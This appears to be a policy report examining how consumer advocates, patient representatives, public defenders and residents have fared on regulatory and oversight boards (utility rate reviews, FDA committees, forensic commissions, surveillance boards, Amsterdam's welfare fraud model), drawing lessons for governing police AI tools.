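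A few communities decide for themselves what research to allow. The Navajo Nation runs an institutional review board that protects its members from studies that offer them no direct benefit, according to *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, a 2010 case study. Near a former nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, a citizens' organisation lets researchers use its records only if the community will get a concrete benefit. The affected people make up these bodies, so outsiders can't outvote them.

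That is harder to arrange for police software. The Navajo Nation has a government that can choose who speaks for it, but the people body cameras record share no organisation. Someone else has to choose their representative, and may choose badly. One of Klitzman's interviewees described an IRB that had trusted an American Indian adviser and later found that the adviser knew little about research in Indian country. A public defender's office at least has a legal duty to many of the people police reports accuse, but not to victims and witnesses. The software might also get their words wrong, so they would need a different representative.

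## What happened when regulators gave consumers and patients a place?

Insurance policyholders, electricity customers and patients are nearly as scattered as the people police cameras record, so when American regulators wanted to hear from them, someone else usually had to choose their representatives. Some representatives could only comment at meetings, while others could vote or take the regulator to court.

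### Insurance policyholders

American states regulate insurance, and their commissioners draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association pays a few consumer representatives to attend its national meetings. They can comment on proposals, but only the commissioners vote.

Schwarcz (2014), in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*, distinguishes two ways to strengthen consumers' side of an argument. A state can set up a government office to represent the public in particular proceedings, or it can help private consumer groups by giving them an advisory panel or repaying their costs of taking part. The second approach is a mild form of the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The book's editors, Carpenter and Moss (2013), write in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* that Schwarcz saw considerable potential in several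 of these programmes and thought the two most successful forms might work best together. The chapter lists Schwarcz's affiliation as the commissioners' association, one of the bodies whose efforts he was judging.

Birny Birnbaum, one of the association's best-known consumer representatives, was less hopeful. He ran a consumer group called the Center for Economic Justice and gave up his funded place around 2010. He complained that the association spent $120,000 on consumer participation, less than the salary of one industry lobbyist, while insurers paid more than a thousand people to press their case. Many of those people were former regulators. He wanted states to collect 50 cents on every insurance policy to fund a public body that would argue for consumers.

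The columnist who reported this in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 sympathised, but said the complaint he heard most often about consumer advocates was that nobody had elected them. He asked who set their agenda and whether they spoke for small businesses as well as families. Policyholders had not elected the insurers' lobbyists either, though premiums paid for the lobbying. But an insurer can dismiss a lobbyist who misrepresents it, and policyholders could not dismiss Birnbaum. People under arrest likewise could not dismiss a public defender from a city's AI board, even if she conceded something they cared about.

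### Electricity customers

Electricity customers have had better-funded advocates, whom elected officials usually appoint. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, count 33 states that have created a public advocate for utility customers since the early 1970s. Governors appoint the head of the office in 15 of these states, and attorneys general do in seven. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million, roughly ten times what the insurance commissioners spent on consumer participation nationwide. Some states raise the money through a charge on utilities or their customers' bills, according to NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022). A city could raise money in a similar way by charging AI vendors an application fee.

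The advocates do most of their work in rate reviews. A company that wants to raise its prices applies to the state's utility commission, which decides what costs the company can pass on and how much each class of customer will pay. The commission also sets the company's allowed return on equity, the profit shareholders may earn on their investment. The advocates have a right to see everything the company files. They can call their own expert witnesses and appeal the decision in court, but they have no vote.

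The commission can't simply ignore her, because it has to justify its decision from the evidence, and a court may overturn a decision that the evidence doesn't support. In a 2006 case in Illinois, the power company Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer body, hired an expert who valued the company differently and argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, but its own staff had recommended 10.19%, so the company would probably have lost most of that argument even without the Citizens Utility Board.

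To find out whether advocates generally make a difference, Fremeth and colleagues analysed all 1,349 major rate reviews of electricity companies between 1980 and 2007. They mainly compared each state before and after it created an advocate, adjusting for interest rates, fuel costs and politics. In a given year, a company in a state with an advocate was 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review, which is a large effect given that the average chance was about 28%. Companies seem to have put off asking for more money when they expected opposition.

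That makes the advocates' effect on decisions harder to measure. If companies with weak cases stay away, the commission sees stronger applications, and its decisions look more generous. After correcting for this, Fremeth and colleagues estimated that an advocate lowered the allowed return by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 13.5%. For a typical company with $1.75 billion of shareholders' equity, that reduction is worth $7.9 million a year, or about $6 off each household's annual bill.

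Advocates were associated with a larger saving. In states that had one, households paid less relative to businesses, which was worth about $42 a year to an average household. This estimate is shaky, since only three states created an advocate in the period it covers. If it is right, most of the households' gain came from other customers rather than from the companies. Fremeth and colleagues had expected advocates to favour households because the politicians who appoint them need votes, although most advocates are supposed to represent every kind of customer.

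Appointment by elected officials therefore partly answers the complaint that nobody chose the advocate, but it may also influence whom she helps. If a mayor appointed one person to represent "the public" on an AI board, that person might put homeowners worried about burglary ahead of people the police often stop.

A state might also create an advocate at a time when its politicians are turning against power companies for other reasons. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that political conditions predicted which states created one better than rising fuel costs did. Fremeth and colleagues tried to get round this problem by using whether each state had an ombudsman to investigate complaints against the government. Ombudsmen take no part in rate reviews, so they should be linked to the commission's decisions only because states that have them also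 tend to create consumer advocates. With this method, the estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. But states with ombudsmen may also appoint stricter commissioners, and some of the estimated effect would then be due to the commissioners rather than the advocates. The evidence that advocates lower returns is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

A lower return isn't always a better decision. If the commission sets it too low, the company may delay repairs and new power lines, and customers will pay for that later. Companies also adapt to opposition. Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2016), in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, argue that firms facing organised opponents at hearings work harder to build their own support. A police software vendor could, for example, bring crime victims to speak for its product.

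Much of the advocates' success probably comes from the rules and resources that accompany their place at the hearing. A city that copied this arrangement would give the public defender's office the vendor's complete test results, money for an expert and a right of appeal, and would require its board to explain its decisions. The public defender might achieve more with these than with a vote. But a power company needs its state's permission and will have to ask again in a few years, while a software vendor that dislikes one city's questions can sell to another.

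### Patients and consumers at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some lay representatives an advisory vote. When it is unsure about a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote on a recommendation. By law, these committees include a consumer representative. The FDA has also appointed patient representatives since 1991, according to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026). A representative of the drug industry can speak but not vote.

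Consumer and patient representatives on FDA advisory committees have never had uniform voting rights. Zuckerman (2006), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, reported that they voted on drugs but not on medical devices. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, some committees have no patient representative, and not all patient representatives can vote.

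The FDA makes the final decision, but it usually follows the committee. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Joseph Daval and colleagues examined 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency followed the committee's recommendation 262 times, or 88%. It followed 97% of the votes in favour of approving a new drug, according to RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*. The study also found that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval, so a sceptical vote counts for less than a favourable one. The agency can also decide without consulting a committee. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021.

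Two studies have compared how different kinds of members vote. Zuckerman, whose research centre works on health and safety, read the transcripts of six randomly chosen drug committees from 1998 to 2005 and found that consumer representatives supported approval about as often as doctors did. The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers far more votes, 5,719 between 1997 and 2012. In its statistical model, which adjusts for other differences, consumer representatives were 22% less likely than experts to vote for approval, and patient representatives were 34% more likely. These figures appear to describe odds, which make modest differences look large. The table shows the plain percentages.

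| Share voting for approval | Doctors or experts | Consumer representatives | Patient representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman, 1998–2005 | 73% | 75% | 3 votes out of 3 |
| Searle, 1997–2012, members with no financial conflict | 63% | 56% | 68% |
| Searle, 1997–2012, members with a financial conflict | 64% | 69% | 86% |

If the middle row is right, replacing one expert with a consumer representative would reduce the expected number of votes for approval by 0.07. Committees in Zuckerman's sample averaged ten voting members, so this would seldom alter a recommendation. Consumer representatives have been slightly more sceptical than the experts, but not opponents, while patient representatives have been slightly more inclined to approve.

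The bottom row suggests that lay members with financial ties to drug companies are even more favourable. The institute calls these differences statistically significant, but the evidence is fairly weak, because few lay members had such ties and gaps this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the ties made no difference. Most of the conflicts in the study involved a competitor of the company applying, so the pattern is harder to explain as loyalty to the applicant. Lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on the institute's board of overseers, and drug companies would welcome the study's main conclusion, that conflicts of interest made little difference to the committees' decisions.

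A representative might still persuade her colleagues. Zuckerman found committee members who voiced serious doubts about a drug and then voted for it, and some described pressure to conform. In 1999, all the voting members of one committee, including any consumer representative, supported the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew because of heart risks. *Assessing Perspectivalism in Patient Participation* (2018), an analysis of 163 drug committee meetings, concludes that the two lay seats do not adequately ensure that committees consider patients' experiences.

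Drug companies often fund the groups behind these representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz looked up the outside activities of everyone who held a patient or consumer seat at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that had taken drug-company money that year. At 11%, the money came from the company whose product the committee was reviewing. The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The true figures may be higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they could not find its donor list.

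They did not test whether the money changed anyone's vote. A company has reason to fund patients who already want its drug, so a donation doesn't prove that the company bought their opinion. Kanter wrote in *Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers* (2016) that patients who want more treatments are "natural allies" of companies that want to sell them. The same article describes a study of the FDA's cancer drugs committee in which more than 90% of the 103 cancer patients who spoke from the floor supported approval. Only six speakers of any kind objected, and none of them reported financial ties.

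Even so, patients can tell a committee things its experts don't know. A researcher who studied years of their testimony pointed out in Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that some have already taken the drug in a trial. A public defender's clients could likewise tell an AI board what happened when a report got their words wrong.

The consumer seat comes closer to the one reformers want on AI boards, but the FDA has had trouble filling it, and reserving a seat for a consumer does not make the agency look for one who will argue. The FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Roster* (2025) shows that the seat on the cancer drugs committee was vacant in May 2025. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests* reports that public-interest groups have told the agency that many consumer seats are empty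 or held by people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups.

### AIDS activists on trial committees

The experience of AIDS activists shows that an affected group can have a lot of influence if it gets a place early enough, and that its members may want faster approval. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS had few treatments and little time, and many saw the FDA and the government's researchers as obstacles. Groups such as ACT UP protested against both. Around 1990, activists won places on the committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federally funded network that planned and ran many of the drug trials, and some became voting members.

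The sociologist Steven Epstein, who wrote a history of the movement, describes how activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with the scientists. They objected to trials that excluded people taking other medicines. Researchers wanted this exclusion because it gave cleaner results, but a patient might have to give up a drug that was preventing pneumonia to join. Activists pointed out that desperate people would lie about what they were taking, which would spoil the results anyway. They pressed for broader entry rules to include more women and more people who had injected drugs. Some leading scientists agreed with them, and the network changed how it designed trials.

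The activists had an advantage that most lay members lack, because the trials needed volunteers and people with AIDS could refuse to join or quietly break the rules. People under arrest have no comparable power over a police department's software. Some of the activists' influence must also have come from the protests, not just from the seats.

AIDS activists often wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster and on less evidence, such as changes in blood-cell counts, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer. On an AI board, they would have opposed delay. But they did not all agree. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA to require a larger trial of a new drug, saquinavir, before approving it, and other activists objected. An agency with one seat reserved for "people with AIDS" would have heard whichever side its representative was on.

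### Opponents who help write the rule

In negotiated rulemaking, a federal agency invites the groups that would normally fight over a new regulation to draft it together. Officials, manufacturers and environmental groups might negotiate a pollution rule, for example. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, explain that under a 1990 law the agency must announce the negotiations, and any group that the rule might significantly affect can apply to take part. The committee works by consensus, so one participant can usually block an agreement, but the agency can still write its own rule. Even when everyone agrees, the agency has to publish the draft for public comment, and anyone with legal standing can challenge the final rule in court.

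Supporters hoped that people who had written a rule together would finish sooner and sue less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used the method more than most agencies, commissioned an early study that concluded its first seven negotiations were quicker and cheaper. But in 1997 the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared negotiated rules with conventional ones and found little saving in time and no reduction in lawsuits. Freeman and Langbein note that his methods were controversial, and they think time and lawsuits aren't the most important things to measure anyway.

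They rely instead on Langbein's earlier research with Neil Kerwin, in which the two asked people involved in both kinds of EPA rule about their experience. Those who had negotiated said they learned more, were more satisfied and ended up with better rules, whether they came from business, environmental groups or government. Two-thirds of the negotiators thought they had substantially affected the outcome, but Kerwin and Langbein found that the agency was about equally responsive to outside groups under both methods. Even so, 95% of the negotiators named something they disliked.

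Participants who thought a rule was better for their own organisation also rated the process more highly, but negotiators remained more satisfied after Kerwin and Langbein allowed for this. Negotiators may also have been more satisfied because people who have spent months on a negotiation want to believe it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein consider this largely irrelevant, because a rule that participants accept is easier to live with, whatever their reasons for accepting it.

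That reasoning works better for the participants than for anyone else. If a public defender, the police and a vendor spent six months agreeing on conditions for report-writing software, they might all be pleased with rules that did nothing for defendants. Kerwin and Langbein did not measure whether negotiated rules were objectively better. Langbein also argued from her own data that agencies should negotiate more often, and the EPA had supported the research.

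Smaller groups found the process expensive. Environmental organisations found it harder to decide whether to take part than large companies or state regulators did, and poorer groups said they had fewer resources than the parties they were negotiating with. Freeman and Langbein saw no sign that this distorted the results, but a group that could not afford to take part would have had little chance to complain about the results. A public defender's office would have to take a lawyer away from clients for each month of bargaining over software.

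### Which results are about decisions

Only the electricity research estimated, in money, what representatives changed for the people they represented. Coglianese also measured outcomes, but delays and lawsuits are weak evidence of whether a rule protects anyone. At the FDA, researchers counted votes but did not establish whether the lay seats had led to safer medicines or kept useful ones from patients. Schwarcz judged how far insurance programmes could strengthen consumers' influence, not whether they had lowered premiums or got more claims paid. Kerwin and Langbein's evidence is mainly about satisfaction, and it comes from participants rather than the people who had to breathe the air.

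## What happens when defence lawyers and residents help govern police technology?

The most direct proposal for police AI would give a public defender a vote, which consumer advocates at electricity hearings don't have. The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, a model law for American states, describes a state authority that would write and enforce rules for police AI. The attorney general, the head of the state police, the state public defender and the state's chief technology officer would sit on it, along with members of civil rights and civil liberties organisations. Defence lawyers already sit on commissions that oversee forensic science, and residents sit on city boards that review surveillance tools, so there is some record of what people in these seats achieve.

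### A public defender's vote on police AI

The authority could act only with the approval of a majority of its members. The model law doesn't fix the number of civil liberties seats, which affects who could form that majority. With two, the authority would have six members and need four votes, so the attorney general, the police and the technology officer would need the support of the public defender or a civil liberties member to approve a tool. With three, the public defender and the civil liberties members would have enough votes to approve or reject a tool by themselves. In either case, the public defender could not block a tool alone, but she and the civil liberties members could block one by voting together.

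The public defender would often have nothing to vote on. The model law offers four ways to approve a police AI system. The legislature can approve it for the whole state, or a city council can approve it locally if the state has not. The legislature can also approve a general category, such as biometric tools, and let either the authority or each police department choose particular products. The public defender votes on a product only if the authority makes that choice. A state could also give the authority's powers to an existing office, such as the attorney general's, and then she might have no seat.

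The model law covers systems that create or summarise evidence in a criminal investigation, which would include report-drafting software. A department would have to state what the software was for, show that it performed as expected by current standards, and set out its benefits, costs and risks. The authority could approve it only if the benefits justified the risks. The Policing Project also wants vendors to supply test results showing how accurate their products are for different demographic groups. That would fill a gap in what vendors disclose. Axon refused to tell Dan Clark, a prosecutor in King County, how often Draft One makes things up, according to *AI in Criminal Justice*, a Stanford Law School report (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026).

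A department could ask for a waiver if its tool closely resembled one the state had already approved, or if an assessment would seriously obstruct its work. Anyone could see these waivers, and a public defender would want to read them carefully, because a vendor can easily describe a new model as much the same as the old one.

### New York's dispute over family DNA

New York created its Commission on Forensic Science in 1994 to oversee crime laboratories and the state's DNA database. The law reserves one of the commission's 14 seats for a public defence lawyer and another for a private one, according to Wilson (2023) in *Matter of Stevens v New York State Div. of Criminal Justice Servs*, a ruling by the state's highest court. Defence organisations recommend both lawyers. The police and prosecutors have one seat each, and most of the others go to officials, scientists and laboratory directors.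 One goes to a lawyer or judge with a background in privacy and biomedical ethics.

The commission's hardest dispute was over familial searches. An ordinary search of the database looks for the person who left DNA at a crime scene. A familial search looks for people in the database who might be that person's father, son or brother, so that detectives can investigate the family. This can solve a murder when other methods have failed, but it can also lead detectives to investigate someone who has done nothing wrong.

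In December 2009 the commission took a first step by letting police follow up near matches found by chance in an ordinary search. The vote was 7–4, according to *Policy Relaxing Scientific Standards for Use of DNA in Crime Investigations* (2009), a statement by the NYCLU, a civil liberties group that opposed the policy. At least two of the four votes against must have come from outside the defence seats. Newsday's *State panel to consider new DNA technique to ID crime suspects* reports that familial searching later needed at least seven members' consent. If the same rule applied in 2009, one fewer vote in favour would have blocked the policy.

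The rule that followed still prohibited deliberate familial searches. The commission reconsidered in 2016, when prosecutors wanted to run one in the murder of Karina Vetrano, a jogger, according to Fox News' *New York OKs family DNA searches for suspects amid debate*. Her father, who also belonged to an affected group as a victim's relative, campaigned for the technique.

In April 2017, the commission's members acknowledged that the draft rule might let police search too readily (Gothamist, 2017). It covered any crime that posed a "significant public safety threat", a phrase that could be read broadly. Marvin Schechter, a defence lawyer on the commission, wrote a letter objecting to closed meetings and to the lack of a rule that police must exhaust other leads first. *State Panel Approves Police Use Of Controversial Familial DNA Records Searches* (Tempey, 2017) covers the letter and reports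 that the commission approved the policy in June by 9 votes to 2. Despite the earlier doubts, only two members voted against it, and both could have been the holders of the two defence seats.

The final rule kept the phrase about public safety. Police and prosecutors must certify that they have made "reasonable investigative efforts" or that the case is urgent, which is weaker than requiring them to exhaust other leads. State officials check each application twice, and investigators need training before they see any names. It isn't clear whether the defence members won any of these conditions. Relatives get no notice or chance to object before detectives start investigating them.

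The state later had to defend the rule in court, and the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellants* (2022) gives the results up to the middle of that year. Officials had received 53 applications, ten of them resubmissions, and approved 37 searches. Laboratories had completed 30, and two had led to arrests, both for the murders of young girls decades earlier. If the defence members had blocked the rule, those cases might still be unsolved. But the number of arrests doesn't account for any innocent relatives whom detectives questioned, and the opponents were worried about those people.

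Two Black men who had never been convicted of a crime, each with a brother in the database, challenged the rule. An appeal court struck it down in 2022, and the highest court restored it in October 2023. Three judges dissented, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2023). The main question was whether the legislature had given the commission the power to make the rule. Chief Judge Wilson thought it had, partly because of who sat on the commission. He reasoned that the legislature had left technical standards to a panel of scientists and had trusted this more varied group to balance investigations against privacy. The defence seats, which had not stopped familial searching, therefore helped it survive in court.

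Critics of such seats worry about co-optation, in which opponents soften once they are brought into the body they opposed. Something similar could happen in New York without anyone softening, because a defence lawyer could vote no every time and still make the commission's decisions look more balanced to a judge.

### Forensic commissions in Texas and Washington

The Texas Forensic Science Commission, which the legislature created in 2005, has nine members. One is a prosecutor, one is a defence lawyer, and most of the others are scientists. In 2009 the defence lawyer, Sam Bassett, was its chair, and the commission was examining the arson evidence against Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed five years earlier. Governor Rick Perry replaced Bassett and two other members two days before the commission was due to hear from a fire scientist who had found no scientific basis for that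 evidence. The new chair, a district attorney, cancelled the hearing. Perry, who had declined to postpone the execution, said the members' terms had expired.

A defence lawyer who chairs a commission evidently isn't secure if the politician under scrutiny can replace him. The commission continued, though, and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, asked it to examine bite-mark comparisons. In 2016 the commission recommended that courts stop admitting such comparisons until research supported them. Only one of its nine members was a defence lawyer, so the recommendation depended on persuading scientists.

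The US Justice Department's National Commission on Forensic Science lasted only from 2013 to 2017. Its members included Peter Neufeld, a founder of the Innocence Project, and Julia Leighton, from the public defender service in Washington, DC. The commission could only give advice, but the department took some of it. For example, the attorney general told federal laboratories to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty" in reports and testimony. Defence lawyers had good reason to want the phrase dropped, because a jury could easily mistake it for a measured level of confidence.

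Defence lawyers also care about how much forensic evidence prosecutors hand over before a trial. In January 2015 the department decided this was outside the commission's scope. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge on the commission, resigned in protest, and within days the department reversed its decision and he returned. A public defender's resignation might have attracted less attention, because people expect public defenders to disagree with prosecutors.

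Astrachan and colleagues interviewed people who had taken part in the national commission. They attributed its influence to a clear set of problems to work on, subcommittees that could study technical questions at length, and a position close to the department's leaders but outside their control. The department still let the commission's charter expire in April 2017, after a change of president.

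The FBI's advisory board on shared criminal records has lasted much longer. It reported that the bureau adopted 96% of its recommendations in 2025. Nearly all of its 35 members work in law enforcement, so they may seldom give the bureau advice it dislikes. The board also has leverage, because police departments that break its standards can lose access to the records. Judging boards by how often agencies take their advice would favour this one over the national commission, even though hardly any of its members are likely to object.

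### Massachusetts and facial recognition

A Massachusetts police reform law passed at the end of 2020 brought opponents and police together on a temporary commission on facial recognition. The commission had places for the state's public defender agency, the ACLU and the NAACP, as well as police and prosecutors. In 2022 it recommended that police generally get a warrant before running a search, that the state police handle the searches, and that defendants learn when police had used the technology against them. It also opposed using facial recognition to track people in public.

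Those are substantial gains for the defence side, especially the disclosure to defendants, which resembles what California's public defenders wanted for AI-written reports. But the commission could not enact its recommendations, and legislators were still filing bills to do so in 2023. The police also stood to gain from the bargain, since it would let them keep using facial recognition in investigations. The ACLU had campaigned for much tighter limits.

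### Sentencing commissions as a model

Astrachan and colleagues wrote their report with the Council on Criminal Justice's AI task force, which was looking for ways to put its principles for police and courts into practice. They compared several kinds of public body and thought sentencing commissions came closest to combining expertise, stability and openness.

North Carolina's sentencing commission has 29 members, including judges, prosecutors, public defenders and people who have been in prison. It recommends changes to the legislature, which decides. Minnesota's commission has 13 members, including defence lawyers, a representative of crime victims and someone who has completed a sentence, and its guidelines bind the courts. Its chairs often seek unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, because judges and legislators more readily accept proposals that have broad agreement. Seeking near-unanimity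 gives a defence lawyer some of the bargaining power of a lone juror holding out against a verdict, but it also puts more pressure on her to settle for a weak compromise.

Both commissions employ permanent researchers. Astrachan and colleagues want AI bodies to do the same, so that representatives of different groups can rely on technical staff. Defence members would probably benefit most, because a public defender without staff has nobody to explain a product, whereas the police can ask the vendor. In Philadelphia murder cases, defence lawyers achieved much more when they had investigators and money for experts.

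The comparison with sentencing commissions has limits. Astrachan and colleagues assessed how the commissions were designed and how they worked, not whether defence seats had made sentences fairer. Sentencing also produces records that a commission can learn from. When Minnesota's judges often depart from a guideline, the commission's staff take it as a sign that the guideline may be wrong. An AI review board would need similar records for police reports, such as a regular count of officers' corrections to drafts, but Draft One doesn't keep the drafts.

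### What residents' boards have changed

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a protest against a planned surveillance centre. In 2013 residents learned that the centre would bring together the city's cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. After angry council meetings, the city cut back the plan and asked a citizens' committee to write a privacy policy for what was left. In 2016 the committee became a permanent commission that advises the council. Its chair, Brian Hofer, was a declared critic who also ran a campaign group that opposes abuses of state power.

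By June 2022 the commission had approved almost every technology it considered, usually with conditions, according to a city official in *Cities turn to privacy boards to rebuild trust* (Wray, 2022). Hofer said the council had overruled the commission only once, on a minor point about sharing data. When the city wanted cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, the commission recommended that the police not have access to the footage. Officials asked what would happen if a camera recorded a murder, and the two sides drew up a list of violent crimes for which the city must give the police the footage.

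The commission has also found things that others missed. Vincent Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* describes how members reviewing a crime-analysis tool in 2020 discovered that it could be used for predictive policing. They proposed a ban, and in January 2021 the council prohibited both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The commission also objected to a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police. The sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the money went to street lighting.

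Boards in other cities have refused less. The table gives the position when Southerland and Wray described them.

| City and date | Tools reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, September 2021 | 8 of the police's 17 | All approved |
| San Francisco, about early 2022 | 2 of the police's 44 | Both approved |
| Berkeley, about early 2022 | 4 | All approved |
| Oakland, June 2022 | No total given | Almost all approved with conditions, two technologies banned |

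The San Francisco figures provide little evidence about opponents, because city staff held all but one of the seats on its board. Seattle is a better test because its working group reserved most of its seats for people from organisations that serve heavily surveilled communities, and one member came from the ACLU. The group asked the city to cut the time police could keep licence plate records from 90 days to 45. The council kept the limit at 90 days and didn't have to give a reason, so the members could not tell whether anyone had considered their argument.

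The paperwork was also a burden. The policy for one set of licence plate readers ran to 353 pages. Michelle Merriweather, who led the Urban League in Seattle and sat on the working group, told Southerland that without the ACLU member's expertise the process would have been little more than a "rubber stamp". By early 2022 three of the group's seven seats were empty. San Jose's privacy task force lost five members in about four years, some of whom complained that the city rarely consulted them. Most of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022.

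Even a skilled board depends on the police for its facts. Oakland's commission reviewed licence plate readers for about two years before advising the council, in February 2021, to suspend their use for two years. The police had not carried out the required audits or reported on how they used the readers. The commission looked at individual cases and found one in which a reader had been instrumental in solving a crime. Hofer sued the city that September, and the police went on using the readers. Hofer told Wray that such boards have to take the police's statistics "at face value", and he wanted an independent auditor to check them.

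### Who decides what a board reviews

In 2023 San Diego's privacy board advised the council to reject a police plan to put cameras and licence plate readers on 500 street lights, but the council approved it. In December 2025 the city acquired Flock Nova, which combines licence plate records, emergency calls and other police data, without telling the board or the council.

The police said an exemption added in 2024 applied because the software only analysed data from technology the city had already approved. The board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute that decision, Axios reported, but he asked to help decide close cases. A councilmember called the use of the exemption "intentional and planned". The police say they are not using the software.

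That exemption could cover a large share of police AI. Body cameras recorded audio for years before anyone sold software to turn it into reports, so a department could argue that Draft One only analyses recordings the city already has. A public defender on the board would have more influence if the board, or someone independent of the police, decided which products needed review.

West Midlands Police, in England, has an ethics committee that advises on data projects. Its members are chosen more for their expertise and independence than for any opposition to the projects. The committee publishes its papers, and those from 2020 showed that a coding error had made a system for predicting serious violence look far more accurate than it was, and the project stopped. The developers had found the error, not the committee, but publication let outsiders learn about it. A public defender in another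 city could then have asked her own police whether they had checked for the same mistake.

### Using a board to abolish the technology

Some people who join or lobby these boards want to end police surveillance, not write better rules for it. Many of them distrust the boards, because a tool that has passed a public review is harder to attack than one the police bought in secret. Hofer, who defends Oakland's model, made much the same point to Wray, saying that police officers who take part in good faith "know if we bless it, their life is so much easier".

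Southerland, a law professor at New York University, accepts the abolitionists' criticism but thinks they should use the boards anyway. He says surveillance laws could work as a ratchet, with each disclosure or restriction helping campaigners win the next. In Seattle, a resident's records request revealed that a detective had used facial recognition from Clearview AI. Because the city had a surveillance law, this broke a rule as well as alarming people. Campaigners pressed for further restrictions, and King County banned its government from using facial recognition.

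As the table shows, the ratchet is not automatic. Southerland finds little evidence that these laws have been central to stopping police technology, except for bans on particular kinds. He would give more power to people within the criminal justice system whose interests match those of the communities police watch most closely. Public defenders fit that description, though many would be satisfied with accurate reports and saved drafts.

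An abolitionist can still be useful to colleagues who disagree with her. Oakland's members could recognise predictive policing in a product without supporting it. But the police have less reason to be frank with someone who will use every admission to seek a ban, so a board that relies on the police for data may learn less. A duty to disclose test results, with a penalty for ignoring it, would make the board less dependent on goodwill.

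### Who benefits from delay

Police and city officials complain that reviews take too long. San Diego's ordinance applied to hundreds of tools the city already used, and officials said reviewing them all was unworkable. That objection helped lead to the 2024 exemptions. The complaint has some merit. New York's commission took up familial searching in the autumn of 2016, and the rule took effect a year later. By then police had arrested a suspect in the Vetrano case without familial searching, but in another case the delay might have kept them from finding one.

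Delay hurts the police only when they can't use a tool until the board has finished reviewing it. San Francisco let its police keep using existing technology during the review, so they had no reason to hurry. More than two years after the law passed, 42 of their 44 tools still had no approved policy. A public defender who asked for more time to study an application there would have prolonged the use of the tool she opposed.

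The model law tries to limit delay on both sides. It allows waivers and small trials for new systems, and its drafters think departments should have no more than a year to assess the ones they already use. A city could go further and let permission for existing tools expire if the review isn't finished by a fixed date. The police would then have a reason to send the board complete information early. The board would need a deadline too, or an opponent could block a useful tool by repeatedly asking for more reports.

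## What happens when welfare recipients and employees have a formal say over AI?

Seattle and San Diego gave affected groups some of the seats on a board. In Amsterdam, a council made up entirely of welfare recipients and their representatives reviewed an AI system that would check welfare applications, but it could only advise. German employees have a stronger right, because an employer needs the agreement of their elected representatives before introducing software that could monitor them.

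### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection. These figures come from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

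The city had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, their previous benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. The city chose a type of model that let staff see how it calculated scores, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations by city employees, so it could learn their prejudices along with the real signs of a faulty application.

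The first version's fairness depended on how it was measured, as these figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
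| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. By the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off. When two groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

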